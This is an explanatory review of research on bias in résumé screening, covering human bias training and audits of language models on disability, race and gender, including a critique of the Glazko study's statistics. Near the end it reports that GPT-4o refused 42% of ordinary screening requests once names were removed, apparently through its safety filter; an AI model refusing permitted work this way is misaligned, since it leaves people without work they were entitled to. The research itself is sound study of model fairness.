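The experiment provides only indirect evidence on whether the effect lasts. Managers who opened several vacancies received the email only for the first, so the researchers could compare a manager's first vacancy with later ones. They had expected the effect to fade, but they found no significant difference. The estimated effect on hiring women was 1.1 points at the first vacancy and 2.9 points at later ones, with wide margins of error. The vacancies all fell within about six months, and managers with many vacancies may differ from the rest.

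This result doesn't fit well with the theory behind the video. If the message works because managers see it just before the decision, it should work less well at a later vacancy when they get no reminder. The researchers concede that timing may matter less than they had assumed. To test this directly, they would need to send the same video to some managers months before a hiring decision, which they didn't do in this experiment.

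### Training for résumé screening itself

Derous, Nguyen and Ryan (2021), in *Reducing ethnic discrimination in resume-screening*, more directly measured both bias and how long the effects of training lasted. Participants evaluated applicants before training, shortly after it and three months later. Some received a culture-general assimilator, an exercise in which trainees read about misunderstandings between people from different cultures and work out the best explanation. Others practised structured free recall, in which a rater recalls specific details about an applicant before giving a score, to rely less on a general impression.

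Before training, participants rated ethnic-minority applicants less favourably than majority applicants. Both methods reduced this discrimination at first, but it had returned three months later. The assimilator also made participants more confident that they could suppress stereotypes, and that confidence lasted. A firm that asked its recruiters how confident they were after three months would have wrongly concluded that the course was still working.

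The experiment by Derous and colleagues is better evidence about bias than the video experiment, but it measured ratings in a study rather than hiring at a firm. It also shows that the effect of training can wear off even when the training is specific to résumé screening. A firm might therefore do better to repeat the training before each round of hiring, but the study did not test repetition.

### Recruiters who see a model's advice

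When a firm uses a model to screen applicants, the recruiter often sees the model's recommendation before deciding. A biased recommendation can then influence the final choice, even if the recruiter is unbiased. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how closely people follow such recommendations. They recruited participants in the United States through an online research platform and analysed the choices of 528 of them.

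Participants had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four had work histories of similar quality. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose that person. Each remaining selection therefore included two people from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group had two.

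Participants saw no advice in the first round. In the next three rounds they saw recommendations that the researchers had written to imitate an AI system. One set favoured neither group, one was moderately biased, and one recommended candidates from one group only. The researchers based the strength of the moderate bias on a simulation with real language models. For some participants, they reversed the direction of the bias in both biased sets. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

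| Advice | Rate at which the advice favoured White candidates | Rate at which participants chose a White majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only White candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| No White candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

Without recommendations, participants had no significant preference for either group, so the bias in the other rows came from the recommendations. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants reproduced the bias almost exactly. When the recommendations completely favoured one group, participants departed from them only about one time in ten. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were much less likely to choose mostly White candidates for a high-status job when no White candidate was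 recommended.

The design probably makes people look more willing to follow a model's advice than they would be in practice. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the advice to break a tie, and they were not choosing future colleagues. The experiment does not show that a recruiter would reject a clearly stronger applicant on a model's advice. But audits of hiring bias also compare equally good candidates, and in that situation a person who reviews the model's choices may offer little protection against bias.

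Wilson and colleagues also tested something close to a brief bias training. About half of the participants took an implicit association test before screening, and the rest took it afterwards. Firms often use such tests in unconscious bias training. People sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their speed indicates how strongly they associate two ideas, here race and social status.

Participants who screened first tended to favour White candidates more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. Among those who took the test first, this pattern was weaker or reversed, and their preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs was about 13% higher. The paper's abstract presents this as an increase the test can cause, but the evidence is thin because only the overall interaction between job status and task order was significant (*p* = 0.006), and none of the individual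 comparisons was.

The result also does not show that the test made people resist biased advice, because it is an average over rounds with biased advice, neutral advice and no advice. Participants' test scores did not help predict their choices, so any effect of the test may have come simply from reminding people of stereotypes. The researchers did not check whether any effect lasted beyond the session.

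The recommendations had a much larger and more certain effect than the test. If an instruction removes a model's bias, the recruiter's choices will probably become fairer too. If it over-corrects, the recruiter is unlikely to notice and compensate, since participants followed advice against White candidates about as closely as advice in their favour.

### Disability training for employers

Little research on disability training has examined hiring decisions. In *Disability Diversity Training in the Workplace*, Phillips and colleagues (2016) searched for studies of workplace training meant to improve employment outcomes for disabled people. Of 1,322 articles, three qualified. Two concerned injuries among existing employees, and the third was a first test of a more general course. Phillips and colleagues concluded that disability training programmes existed but none had good evidence behind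 it.

Two later reviews do not fill this gap, as neither gives an effect of training on hiring decisions as a main finding. Derbyshire, Jeanes and colleagues (2024), in *Employer-focused interventions targeting disability employment*, reviewed 71 papers on ways to influence employers in high-income countries. The main categories were laws against discrimination, quotas, wage subsidies, part-time sick leave and a gradual return to work, and did not include training. The two measures with consistently good results, part-time sick leave and gradual return, mostly help people keep a job they already have. *Applying training to disability management*, a review that selected 25 items from 387, calls knowledge of the subject fragmented.

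Newer work still relies on questionnaires. *Employer Training Interventions in Supported Employment Workplaces* (2025) studied 60 employers over a year, with nine training sessions that aimed to improve attitudes towards hiring people with intellectual disabilities. The employers answered questions before the training, after it and six months later. A follow-up of that length is unusual, but the questions measured attitudes, which diversity training has often changed without changing behaviour.

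Attitudes are a sensible target for training. *Why Do Employers (Fail to) Hire People with Disabilities?*, a review of 47 studies by Nagtegaal, de Boer and colleagues (2023), found that one of the barriers researchers mention most is employers' expectation that disabled people will be unproductive. A course could correct that belief, but employers may also hesitate for practical reasons. In *Employers' Perspectives on Challenges and Strategies Related To Employment*, a survey of 2,000 American employers, those who said they did not know what workplace adjustments would cost were less likely to have hired someone with a physical disability in the past year. Employers whose leaders were visibly committed, or who offered trial periods of work, were more likely to have done so. The survey does not show whether these practices led to the hiring or followed from it.

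There is no good human benchmark for how much a brief message about disability changes the selection of equally qualified applicants. A trial like the one with the video could help to provide one if it sent managers such a message before they screened matched résumés.

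## The experiment with a disability-justice instruction

In the winter of 2023, Glazko and colleagues ran a similar trial on a language model. They gave GPT-4 a paragraph of instructions about disability justice and had it rank pairs of almost identical résumés, where one résumé in each pair mentioned a disability. They knew of no earlier work that had reduced disability bias in this kind of screening. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with newer models, so the results come from a system few employers would choose today.

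According to the University of Washington (2024), Kate Glazko, then a doctoral student there, got the idea for the experiment after noticing recruiters posting online that they used ChatGPT to summarise résumés and rank candidates. She wondered how it would treat a résumé that implied a disability.

### One résumé and one job

The researchers started with the academic résumé of one of their team, a disabled graduate student in computer science. It was seven pages long and had 49 entries. The control version did not mention disability. They also made six enhanced versions, each adding only four items to the control: a finalist place for a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, a seat on a student panel (listed under DEI service) and membership of a national student association. The added items named depression, autism, blindness, deafness or cerebral palsy in five of the versions, and used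 only the word "disability" in the sixth.

The control résumé lacks the four items altogether, whereas an audit of names changes only one detail. The researchers chose this design because a disabled applicant who fears discrimination may leave such items out. They also worried that removing the disability from an award's title might make the award look more prestigious, since more people could have competed for it. With four extra items, the enhanced résumé is stronger on paper. Jennifer Mankoff, the senior researcher, told the University of Washington that in a fair world it would come first every time.

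All the comparisons were for one job, a student researcher post at a large American software company. The résumé's owner had already passed a recruiter's first screen for it. The researchers adapted their prompts from online guides to recruiting with ChatGPT. They asked the model to explain the job advertisement in plain terms, then to act as an experienced hiring manager and rank the two résumés, and finally to list the pros and cons of each candidate.

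The researchers ran each of the six comparisons ten times with plain GPT-4 and ten times with the instructed version. They also had each version compare the control résumé with an exact copy of itself ten times, for a total of 140 rankings. Each version ranked the identical résumés as tied seven times and placed one above the other three times, so some of the variation in the rankings has nothing to do with disability. The paper does not say whether the researchers varied which résumé came first in the prompt, which can also affect a model's choice.

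### What the instruction told GPT-4

The researchers asked OpenAI's chatbot-building tool for a chatbot that had no ableist bias, followed the principles of disability justice and was committed to DEI. The tool wrote a paragraph of instructions that named the chatbot "Inclusive Insight" and described it as knowledgeable about disabled people's experience and aware that they are underrepresented at work. The chatbot was to review applications "through the lens of disability justice and diversity" and advocate fair and inclusive hiring. Much of the rest of the paragraph was about tone, such as using professional and respectful language and asking politely for clarification.

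The researchers had requested an instruction against ableist bias, but the final paragraph does not explicitly include one. The closest sentence tells the chatbot to avoid assumptions about the abilities of "users", who would be the recruiters typing the questions rather than the applicants. GPT-4 therefore received a DEI instruction with no clear neutrality instruction and no explanation of how to weigh an award or a membership. The University of Washington said the instructions directed the tool not to be ableist, which describes the researchers' request more accurately than the text the model received.

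### Results for each disability

The table shows how many times out of ten each version ranked the enhanced résumé first. The last column, recalculated from these counts with Fisher's exact test, gives the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the instruction had no effect.

| Disability named | Plain GPT-4 | With instruction | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf | 1 | 9 | 0.001 |
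| "Disability" | 5 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 | 0.21 |
| Blind | 5 | 8 | 0.35 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 | 0.35 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| All six (out of 60) | 15 | 37 | below 0.001 |

With the instruction, GPT-4 ranked the enhanced résumé first in 62% of the comparisons, up from 25%. For this résumé and this job, chance is very unlikely to explain so large a rise. More than half of the 22 additional first-place rankings came from two conditions, deafness and unspecified disability, which were also the only two to show a clear improvement individually. Glazko and colleagues reached the same conclusion with one-sided tests. Because six conditions were tested, a cautious threshold for each is a *p*-value below about 0.008, which only deafness meets.

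The results for the other four conditions are inconclusive and don't show that the instruction had no effect. With only ten runs per version, wins would have had to rise from 0 to 5 for the autism résumé, and from 2 to 8 for the cerebral palsy résumé, for a two-sided test to rule out chance. The unchanged result for depression is also compatible with a sizeable rise or fall. The experiment also can't show that bias against depression is harder to correct than bias against autism, since 2 wins and 3 wins in ten are practically the same.

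### Problems with the statistics

The paper gives the totals as 15 and 37 out of 60 in its table of results but out of 70 in the text. The correct denominator is 60, because the other ten comparisons were between the control résumé and its own copy, with no enhanced résumé to choose.

The overall test is also weaker than it looks. The researchers report a significant difference between averages of 2.5 and 6.2 wins per condition, which suggests they compared six numbers with six others. A Mann-Whitney test, the type they name, gives a *p*-value of about 0.03 for those twelve numbers if we assume in advance that the instruction can only help, and about 0.07 if we don't.

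The researchers made a more serious mistake in judging whether the instructed version was fair. They compared the results with two standards, one in which the enhanced résumé should win half the time and one in which it should always win. They used goodness-of-fit tests, in which a significant result means that the data do not fit the standard. They read the tests correctly for plain GPT-4 and concluded that it met neither standard. Both tests were also significant for the instructed version, but the paper concludes that both standards are "successfully being met." The tests show that it met neither, and no model could meet both at once.

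The test against an even split is significant because the instructed version ranked the enhanced résumé first much more than half the time for some disabilities and much less than half the time for others. It did so ten times out of ten for "disability" and nine for deafness, but only three for autism and two for depression. The total, 37 out of 60, is not significantly different from an even split (*p* = 0.09). An employer who checked only the total might conclude that the model now treated disabled applicants evenly, when it strongly favoured some and still put others last most of the time.

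### Ten runs are not ten résumés

GPT-4 can give different answers to the same question because it picks each word partly at random. Repeating a comparison ten times shows how much the answer varies for that pair of résumés, but not how GPT-4 would answer for a different applicant or job.

Suppose a researcher tests *m* résumés and runs each one *k* times. The variance of the average win rate, which is the square of its standard error, is then

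τ² / *m* + σ² / (*mk*)

where τ² is the variance in true win rates between résumés and σ² is the variance between runs of the same résumé. Extra runs reduce only the second term. If true win rates average 50% and typically differ by 20 percentage points from one résumé to another, sixty runs on one résumé leave a standard error of about 21 points, while one run on each of sixty résumés gives about 6.5.

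The experiment used one underlying résumé and one job. The six enhanced versions of the résumé add some variety, but they share all 49 original entries. The *p*-values in the table therefore apply only to this computer scientist and this job, and can't show whether the instruction would help a nurse with a hearing aid or an accountant with depression. Glazko and colleagues acknowledge that they did no large-scale testing, and they call for hundreds of trials per condition on several models.

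### Less ableism, or more credit for diversity work

The instruction could have raised the enhanced résumés' rankings in at least two ways. It may have stopped GPT-4 from treating a disability as a weakness. Or it may have led GPT-4 to reward anything related to diversity, including the panel seat listed under DEI service. An applicant with autism benefits in either case, but in the second the employer has replaced a bias against disability with a preference for diversity-related entries, which is also irrelevant to the job.

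A follow-up test in the spring of 2024 partly separates these explanations. The researchers removed the disability from the four items or replaced it with an unrelated subject, then tested plain GPT-4 again. It ranked the enhanced résumé first ten times out of ten when the items named no group, six times when they concerned athletics and seven times when they concerned Seattle. Plain GPT-4 therefore did not penalize extra awards in general. However, OpenAI had updated GPT-4 between the tests, and six or seven first-place rankings are not clearly different from the five that the "disability" and blind résumés received. The evidence of a penalty in plain GPT-4 is strongest for autism and deafness.

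They did not repeat these tests with the instruction, and none of the replacement items concerned another group that DEI programmes try to help. The experiment lacks a control résumé with, for example, a leadership award for women in computing. The table shows how the instruction should change the number of wins under three simple explanations.

| Extra items on the résumé | It only reduces ableism | It rewards DEI content | It rewards any extra item |
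|---|---|---|---|
| Disability award | More wins | More wins | More wins |
| Award for women in computing | No change | More wins | More wins |
| Seattle award | No change | No change | More wins |

The experiment covers only the first row, where all three explanations predict the same result. The depression résumé had the same kind of DEI panel seat as the others, so it should also have gained if the instruction simply made GPT-4 reward DEI content. It did not gain, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, though ten runs could be too few to detect a modest gain.

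A second control would be a placebo instruction. Plain GPT-4 had no custom instruction, while the instructed version had a paragraph that covered disability justice but also gave it a name and a professional manner. Testing a paragraph of the same length about careful and courteous screening, with no mention of disability, would show whether the disability-justice content made the difference. Chang and colleagues used a placebo course in their trial of online diversity training for the same reason.

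The design also can't detect over-correction. The disabled candidate always had the longer list of achievements, so a model that favoured disabled applicants regardless of merit would score ten out of ten and look fair. If we treat the four items as irrelevant to the job, the gap moved from 50 percentage points against the enhanced résumé to 23 points in its favour. To distinguish reduced bias from over-correction, researchers would need some pairs in which the applicants were equally qualified and others in which the disabled applicant was clearly weaker.

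### How the explanations changed

The researchers asked GPT-4 for pros and cons, so they could examine its stated reasons as well as its choices. Plain GPT-4 often treated the disability items as a distraction from the applicant's work. It wrote that the depression résumé's focus on DEI and "personal challenges" might "detract slightly from the core technical and research-oriented aspects of the role," although the résumé mentioned no challenges. It also described the autism résumé as placing less emphasis on leadership, although that résumé listed one more leadership award than the control.

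Word counts show the same pattern. In plain GPT-4's explanations, "research" appeared 493 times for the enhanced résumés and 664 times for the control, and "experience" appeared 376 and 539 times, even though both described the same research and experience. The term "DEI" appeared 290 times for the enhanced résumés and 113 times for the control, while the enhanced résumés listed three DEI items and the control listed two.

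Glazko and colleagues judged that the instructed version gave fewer ableist explanations, but do not report how many each version gave. The instructed version still confused disability with DEI work. For one résumé, it counted a focus on disability justice as an advantage for DEI, then warned that the candidate might be "less experienced in other areas of research." Both versions used "commendable" only for enhanced résumés, usually before a criticism. The instructed version still used it 23 times, compared with 30 without the instruction.

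These explanations are useful evidence of the stereotypes a recruiter might read, but weaker evidence of why the model ranked the résumés as it did. GPT-4 wrote the pros and cons after the ranking, so they may partly justify a choice it had already made. An instruction could therefore improve either the wording or the ranking without changing the other.

The researchers warn employers against treating the tool as a solution. They would be "dismayed" if readers thought it adequately dealt with GPT-4's ableism, and they ask anyone who reports its successes to report its failures too. They also want employers to test each disability separately because an average can hide continued bias against people with more stigmatised ones, and their own results support this advice.

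### Later audits of disability bias

Researchers have since tested many more models for disability bias, usually by stating the disability openly instead of implying it through awards. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) used the kind of voluntary form that many employers attach to an application. They gave a model three profiles with the same name, sex and race, said the candidates had similar qualifications, and required it to choose one for a job. One candidate reported a disability, one reported none and one declined to answer.

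The researchers ran about 102,000 such comparisons across 16 occupations, from cashier to software developer. They chose these occupations because disabled and non-disabled people work in them at similar rates. They shuffled the order of the profiles and used three wordings of the request. All five models, GPT-4o-mini and four smaller open ones, chose the candidate who reported no disability most often. Declining to answer did not reliably help candidates. Llama 3.2 and Mistral preferred candidates who declined over those who reported a disability, while GPT-4o-mini did the opposite.

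The models' explanations again relied on stereotypes. Mistral inferred from one candidate's lack of a disability that he had built a career without needing adjustments and was probably more confident. But the models had to choose a candidate with no qualifications to compare, so even a slight preference could produce a large gap. The bias was consistent in direction, but the results do not show how often a disability would outweigh a real difference in skill. An employer can avoid this problem without any instruction by keeping the disclosure form out of the model's input.

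*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) provides better evidence of the effect's size. Each of 29 models made 70,800 choices between two candidates, across 177 occupations. The candidates varied in education, experience and skills, and each résumé stated the candidate's sex, race and disability status. Across the 20 models that had been trained to follow instructions, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, disabled candidates were 6% less likely to win than otherwise identical candidates. This means a disabled candidate would win about 48 times in 100 against an equally qualified candidate without a disability. Some individual models favoured the disabled candidate.

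This penalty is much smaller than the one in plain GPT-4, which ranked the enhanced résumé first in only 25 of 100 comparisons. Newer models may be less biased, but the tests also differed. The GPT-4 test disclosed disability through an award that named autism, rather than a line on a form, and used only one person's résumé. Wang and colleagues also contrast the 6% penalty with the 41% penalty in field experiments on human employers. That comparison is rough because the 6% comes from forced choices and the 41% from callbacks.

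The penalty was larger when the model had less information. For candidates whose résumés listed no work experience, the estimates imply that disability lowered the odds of winning by about 11%. This matters for young applicants and for people whose disability has kept them out of work.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the source of the penalty by comparing ten models with earlier versions that had learned only to continue text. Later training to follow instructions and human norms increased the advantage of women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. In the one family of models with fully public training data, examples that argued for equality were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. The researchers suggest that this imbalance helps to explain the result, but they did not test this by retraining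 a model on balanced data.

The earlier versions barely responded to qualifications. Further training doubled the disability penalty but raised the weight of education, experience and skills even more. Measured against education, the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 1.6 years of schooling to about 0.9. Still, training that moved models in favour of women and Black candidates did not do the same for disabled ones, so an employer should not assume that a general DEI instruction, such as a prompt that mentions "diversity", will cover disability.

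### Praise that can also be a bias

A model can favour a disabled candidate and still describe them with stereotypes. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) studied this by having six models write conversations between two hiring managers about an applicant for a job as a schoolteacher or software engineer. The models produced 2,820 conversations about 47 profiles. One baseline profile had no identity details, and the others combined blindness, cerebral palsy or autism with different genders, nationalities and Indian castes.

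The researchers looked for eight kinds of harm. Some are familiar prejudices, such as doubting that a blind teacher could manage a class. Others are forms of praise. Tokenism means valuing candidates mainly for what they add to a firm's diversity, and superhumanisation means crediting them with extraordinary abilities because of their identity. For example, one model's output suggested that an autistic programmer might write bug-free code.

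At least one of the eight harms appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of the baseline conversations. There were only 60 baseline conversations, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Tokenism was among the harms that increased most, and it increased further when the candidate was also a woman, transgender or a Dalit (a member of a caste that has long faced severe discrimination). Four widely used tools for detecting toxic language flagged none of these harms.

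The 99.7% figure depends on a broad definition of harm. The researchers count as harmful the remark that disabled people with the right tools can be as productive as anyone else, because it presents technology as a way to overcome a deficit. Some readers would find that remark harmless or even supportive. The prompts also emphasized the candidate's identity, which made the models likely to discuss it. GPT-5 assigned most of the labels, after its labels for a sample of 100 conversations had matched those of human experts well, though not perfectly.

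Phutane and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not whom they selected, so their results do not reveal a selection gap, but they do bear on what a DEI instruction might change. If a model told to value diversity ranks a deaf applicant first because she would improve the firm's image, the ranking would count as an improvement in a résumé audit, but the reason would count as tokenism under the metrics in *ABLEIST*. Nobody has applied these metrics to a model before and after such an instruction.

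### No replication so far

None of these three later audits tested an instruction meant to reduce disability bias. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the experiment by Glazko and colleagues, and no newer test of a disability-related instruction in résumé screening. When Keita and colleagues reviewed the field in November 2026, the Glazko study was the only one they cited as showing that fairness instructions reduce disability bias. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) still describes disability bias in AI hiring as underexamined.

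In 2024 the research team listed remaining work, including tests of Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, other disabilities, combinations of disability with race and gender, and instructions that work more evenly. Later audits have measured disability bias in Gemini and Llama and examined some of the combinations. They have not tested whether an instruction reduces that bias, so the only direct evidence that one does is still 120 rankings of one person's résumé for one job. Researchers have tested DEI instructions for gender bias on newer models, with much larger samples.

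## When a DEI instruction reduces a gap and when it reverses one

Whether a DEI instruction works depends on what the employer means by "reducing bias". The employer may want a smaller selection gap, whichever group the gap favours. It may want decisions to shift towards a group that has been at a disadvantage. Or it may want the model to identify the better candidate more often. An instruction can achieve any one of these without the others.

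Let *g* be the selection rate of the disadvantaged group minus that of everyone else, in percentage points, so that a negative *g* is a gap against the group. An instruction that shifts decisions by *s* points towards the group changes the gap from *g* to *g* + *s*. A positive *s* makes the gap smaller only if *g* is negative and *s* is less than twice the size of *g*. If there was no gap, or the gap already favoured the group, any shift towards the group makes the gap larger.

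The table shows the same ten-point shift in four imaginary models. Each selects 40% of non-disabled candidates both with and without the instruction.

| Model | Disabled candidates selected, before | After | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 10 points against | None |
| B | 33% | 43% | 7 points against | 3 points in favour |
| C | 35% | 45% | 5 points against | 5 points in favour |
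| D | 40% | 50% | None | 10 points in favour |

The instruction removes the bias in model A and creates a bias of the same size in model D. It over-corrects in models B and C, although B's gap is still smaller than before. Researchers who tested the instruction only on model A would report a complete success, and an employer who then used it with model D would introduce the bias it was trying to prevent.

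A selection gap between equally qualified candidates also can't show whether a model recognises merit. Suppose a model chooses between a disabled and a non-disabled candidate in 100 pairs, and the disabled candidate is clearly better in 50 pairs and clearly worse in the other 50. Without an instruction, the model chooses the disabled candidate in 30 of the pairs where that candidate is better and in none of the others, so it picks the better candidate 80 times. With instruction X, it picks the better candidate in all 100 pairs. With instruction Y, it still chooses the disabled candidate in the same 30 pairs, but also in 20 pairs where that candidate is worse, so it picks the better candidate only 60 times. Disabled candidates win 50 pairs under both instructions, so counting wins would not distinguish them.

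*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) proposes a test that measures fairness and the recognition of merit together, and lets a model abstain when two candidates are equally good. In one set of fairness results, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to choose between Black and White candidates at least 98% of the time. But a model that called every pair a tie would score as well, so the test also needs pairs in which one candidate is clearly better. The main test of a DEI instruction for gender had no such pairs.

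### Where models start

Gao and colleagues audited models using a prompt that didn't mention diversity or fairness, so their results show how much the gaps vary before an employer adds an instruction. The table gives some of the results, including those for gender, which they measured in 13 of the 14 models with 48,048 pairs each.

| Model | Released | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
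|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 0.35 for Black names (not significant) | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.14 for Black names (not significant) | 0.11 for men (not significant) |
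| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

An instruction that shifted every model two points towards Black candidates would almost eliminate the race gap in GPT-3.5-turbo. It would also create a gap of about 2.1 points favouring Black candidates in GPT-5.4-mini and widen the one in GLM-5.1 from 1.6 points to 3.6. A real instruction would probably shift each model by a different amount, but of the 14 models, only GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI has retired, has a clear gap against Black candidates.

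Gao and colleagues suggest that developers caused the reversal through the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms. They did not test this, but Wang and colleagues compared models before and after such training, and their results are consistent with it. If this explanation is right, developers have already shifted their models towards women and Black candidates, and a DEI instruction would shift them further.

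The researchers also report that models that favour Black names tend to favour women, but this pattern depends entirely on the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the race and gender gaps, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.3. Without GPT-3.5-turbo it is about -0.07, or practically zero. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, has the largest gender gap but no significant race gap. An employer therefore can't infer one gap from the other and needs to measure both.

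A model may have a gap close to zero and still change many of its decisions when the name changes. GPT-oss-120b had no significant race gap, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, or 11.7% of the total. Gemma-4-31B had a significant gap of 0.67 points, but its answers differed in only 2.3% of pairs. The models ran at the least random setting, so chance variation between runs probably explains few of these differences. An instruction that only shifted GPT-oss-120b's decisions towards one group would not make them more consistent.

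### When the model sets a salary

The direction of the bias can also depend on what the employer asks the model to do. Most newer models in the audit by Gao and colleagues selected women more often, but the models tested by Keita and colleagues estimated higher salaries for men. The average difference ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year, depending on the model and the kind of recruiter it was told to be. An instruction that shifted every judgment towards women could therefore reduce the gap in pay but widen the gap in interviews.

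GPT-4o-mini appears in both studies. It invited women to interview more often than men, by 1.85 points, but as an ordinary recruiter it estimated $899 more for the male version of a résumé. Most of that gap may come from the résumés' gendered wording, since GPT-4o-mini showed no clear male advantage when the wording was identical. DeepSeek is a better example of the contrast because, as an ordinary recruiter, it still estimated $1,208 more for a man when the wording was identical, while DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women for interviews. However, the two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek.

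Keita and colleagues also tested something similar to a fairness instruction. They told the models to act either as a recruiter under time pressure with no training in reducing bias, or as a senior expert who used standardised methods and had formal training in ethics or fairness. With the second description, they were in effect telling the model that it had taken the kind of course firms give their recruiters.

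The expert role did not reliably narrow the gender gap. The researchers tested three versions of the salary question with each of the five models. In these 15 comparisons, the gap narrowed significantly in seven, widened significantly in two and showed no clear change in six. The significant changes ranged from $250 to $1,004. When the researchers asked for a salary based on the whole profile, which is closest to normal use, the gap narrowed clearly only for GPT-3.5, by $321. The two roles also differed in experience and working methods, so the results can't isolate the effect of mentioning fairness training.

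### A direct test of a DEI sentence

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested an explicit DEI instruction and asked the same models about both hiring and pay. The paper grew out of a 2024 master's thesis and covers seven models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and three sizes of Llama 2.

The researchers used 120 real résumés, five from each of 24 fields of work. In one set of tests, they signalled gender with 25 male and 25 female first names. In another, they used 25 neutral names followed by "he/him", "she/her" or "they/them". They asked each model to rate how qualified the candidate was from 1 to 10, whether it would hire the candidate, and what total pay it would offer. They sent each question as a separate request, so one answer could not influence another.

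They then added a sentence telling the model to honour the company's DEI values by judging every applicant fairly and without bias. This sentence defines DEI values as equal treatment, so it combines a DEI instruction with a neutrality instruction. It does not tell the model to prefer women or any other group. The researchers wanted the added sentence to remove differences between genders without otherwise changing the answers.

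Without the DEI sentence, the models generally favoured women for hiring and rated them as more qualified. Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely than men to be hired. Most models still offered women less pay, but the average difference was under three cents per dollar. Gerszberg and colleagues concluded that neither the DEI sentence nor asking the model to explain its answer reliably reduced bias. Both worked best for pay, where the bias favoured men.

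The paper's appendix gives *p*-values for the gender differences with and without the sentence. A lower *p*-value means stronger evidence that the model treated the genders differently. The table counts how often adding the sentence strengthened or weakened that evidence across 13 comparisons for each question, seven with pronouns and six with gendered names.

| Question | Evidence of a difference became stronger | Became weaker |
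|---|---|---|
| Would you hire this candidate? | 11 | 2 |
| How qualified is the candidate? | 12 | 1 |
| What pay would you offer? | 3 | 10 |

The counts for qualifications and pay compare men with women, while the hiring tests with pronouns also include non-binary candidates. Some of the changes are tiny, but the pattern is what one would expect if the sentence shifted all three judgments towards women. That shift would widen the gap for hiring and qualifications, where women were already ahead, and narrow it for pay, where they were behind, even though the sentence asked for unbiased evaluation.

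This interpretation is uncertain because a *p*-value does not show which group gained or by how much. The sentence may also have changed how many candidates a model hired overall. For example, the *p*-value for Llama 2 7B with pronouns was 1.0 at first, so the model may have given almost everyone the same answer. Any instruction that made its answers more varied could then have revealed an existing preference.

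### The problem with a bias score based on *p*-values

Gerszberg and colleagues measured success with a bias score built from these *p*-values. When there are two genders, the score is in essence

bias = 1 − *p*

and with three genders it combines the results for each pair. A score of 0 is supposed to mean no bias and a score of 1 the most bias. The trouble is that a *p*-value measures the strength of the evidence for a gap, which depends on the amount of data as well as on the size of the gap.

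Suppose a model hires 52% of women and 50% of men. With 1,000 candidates of each gender, the *p*-value is about 0.37 and the bias score is 0.63. With 10,000 of each, the *p*-value is about 0.005 and the score is 0.995. The gap is 2 percentage points in both tests, but the score makes the model look much more biased in the larger one.

The score also performs badly at both ends of the scale. If a model has no bias, its *p*-values will be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its score will average about 0.5 rather than 0. An instruction that did nothing to such a model would seem to reduce its bias about half the time. At the other end, the hiring *p*-value for Llama 2 13B with pronouns fell from about 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻³², but the bias score stayed at 1 to many decimal places.

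Each model gave the same number of answers with and without the DEI instruction, so its *p*-values allow a rough estimate of how the gap changed. For GPT-3.5 with gendered names, the hiring *p*-value fell from 0.012 to about 3 × 10⁻²¹, with 3,000 answers for each gender. If the model hired about half of the candidates in both cases, these values imply gaps of roughly 3 and 12 percentage points. The gaps would be smaller if it hired nearly everyone or almost no one. Hiring rates for each gender, with and without the instruction, would show the change much more clearly.

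A plain neutrality instruction has also failed to remove a preference for women. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, pairing each résumé with 12 male and 12 female first names. On a scale from 1 to 10, women scored 0.16 points higher than men with the same résumé. The researchers then told the models in Japanese to disregard the name and gender completely and not to guess gender from the name. They report that this did not meaningfully reduce the gap. The estimates fell somewhat for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but rose for Llama 3.3.

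When Hoffstedde and colleagues removed the names from the input, almost all of the advantage for women disappeared. Evidently, the models did not reliably ignore names when the input included them. But GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests with the names removed, apparently because the replacement text triggered its safety filter.

### Inclusive wording in a job advertisement

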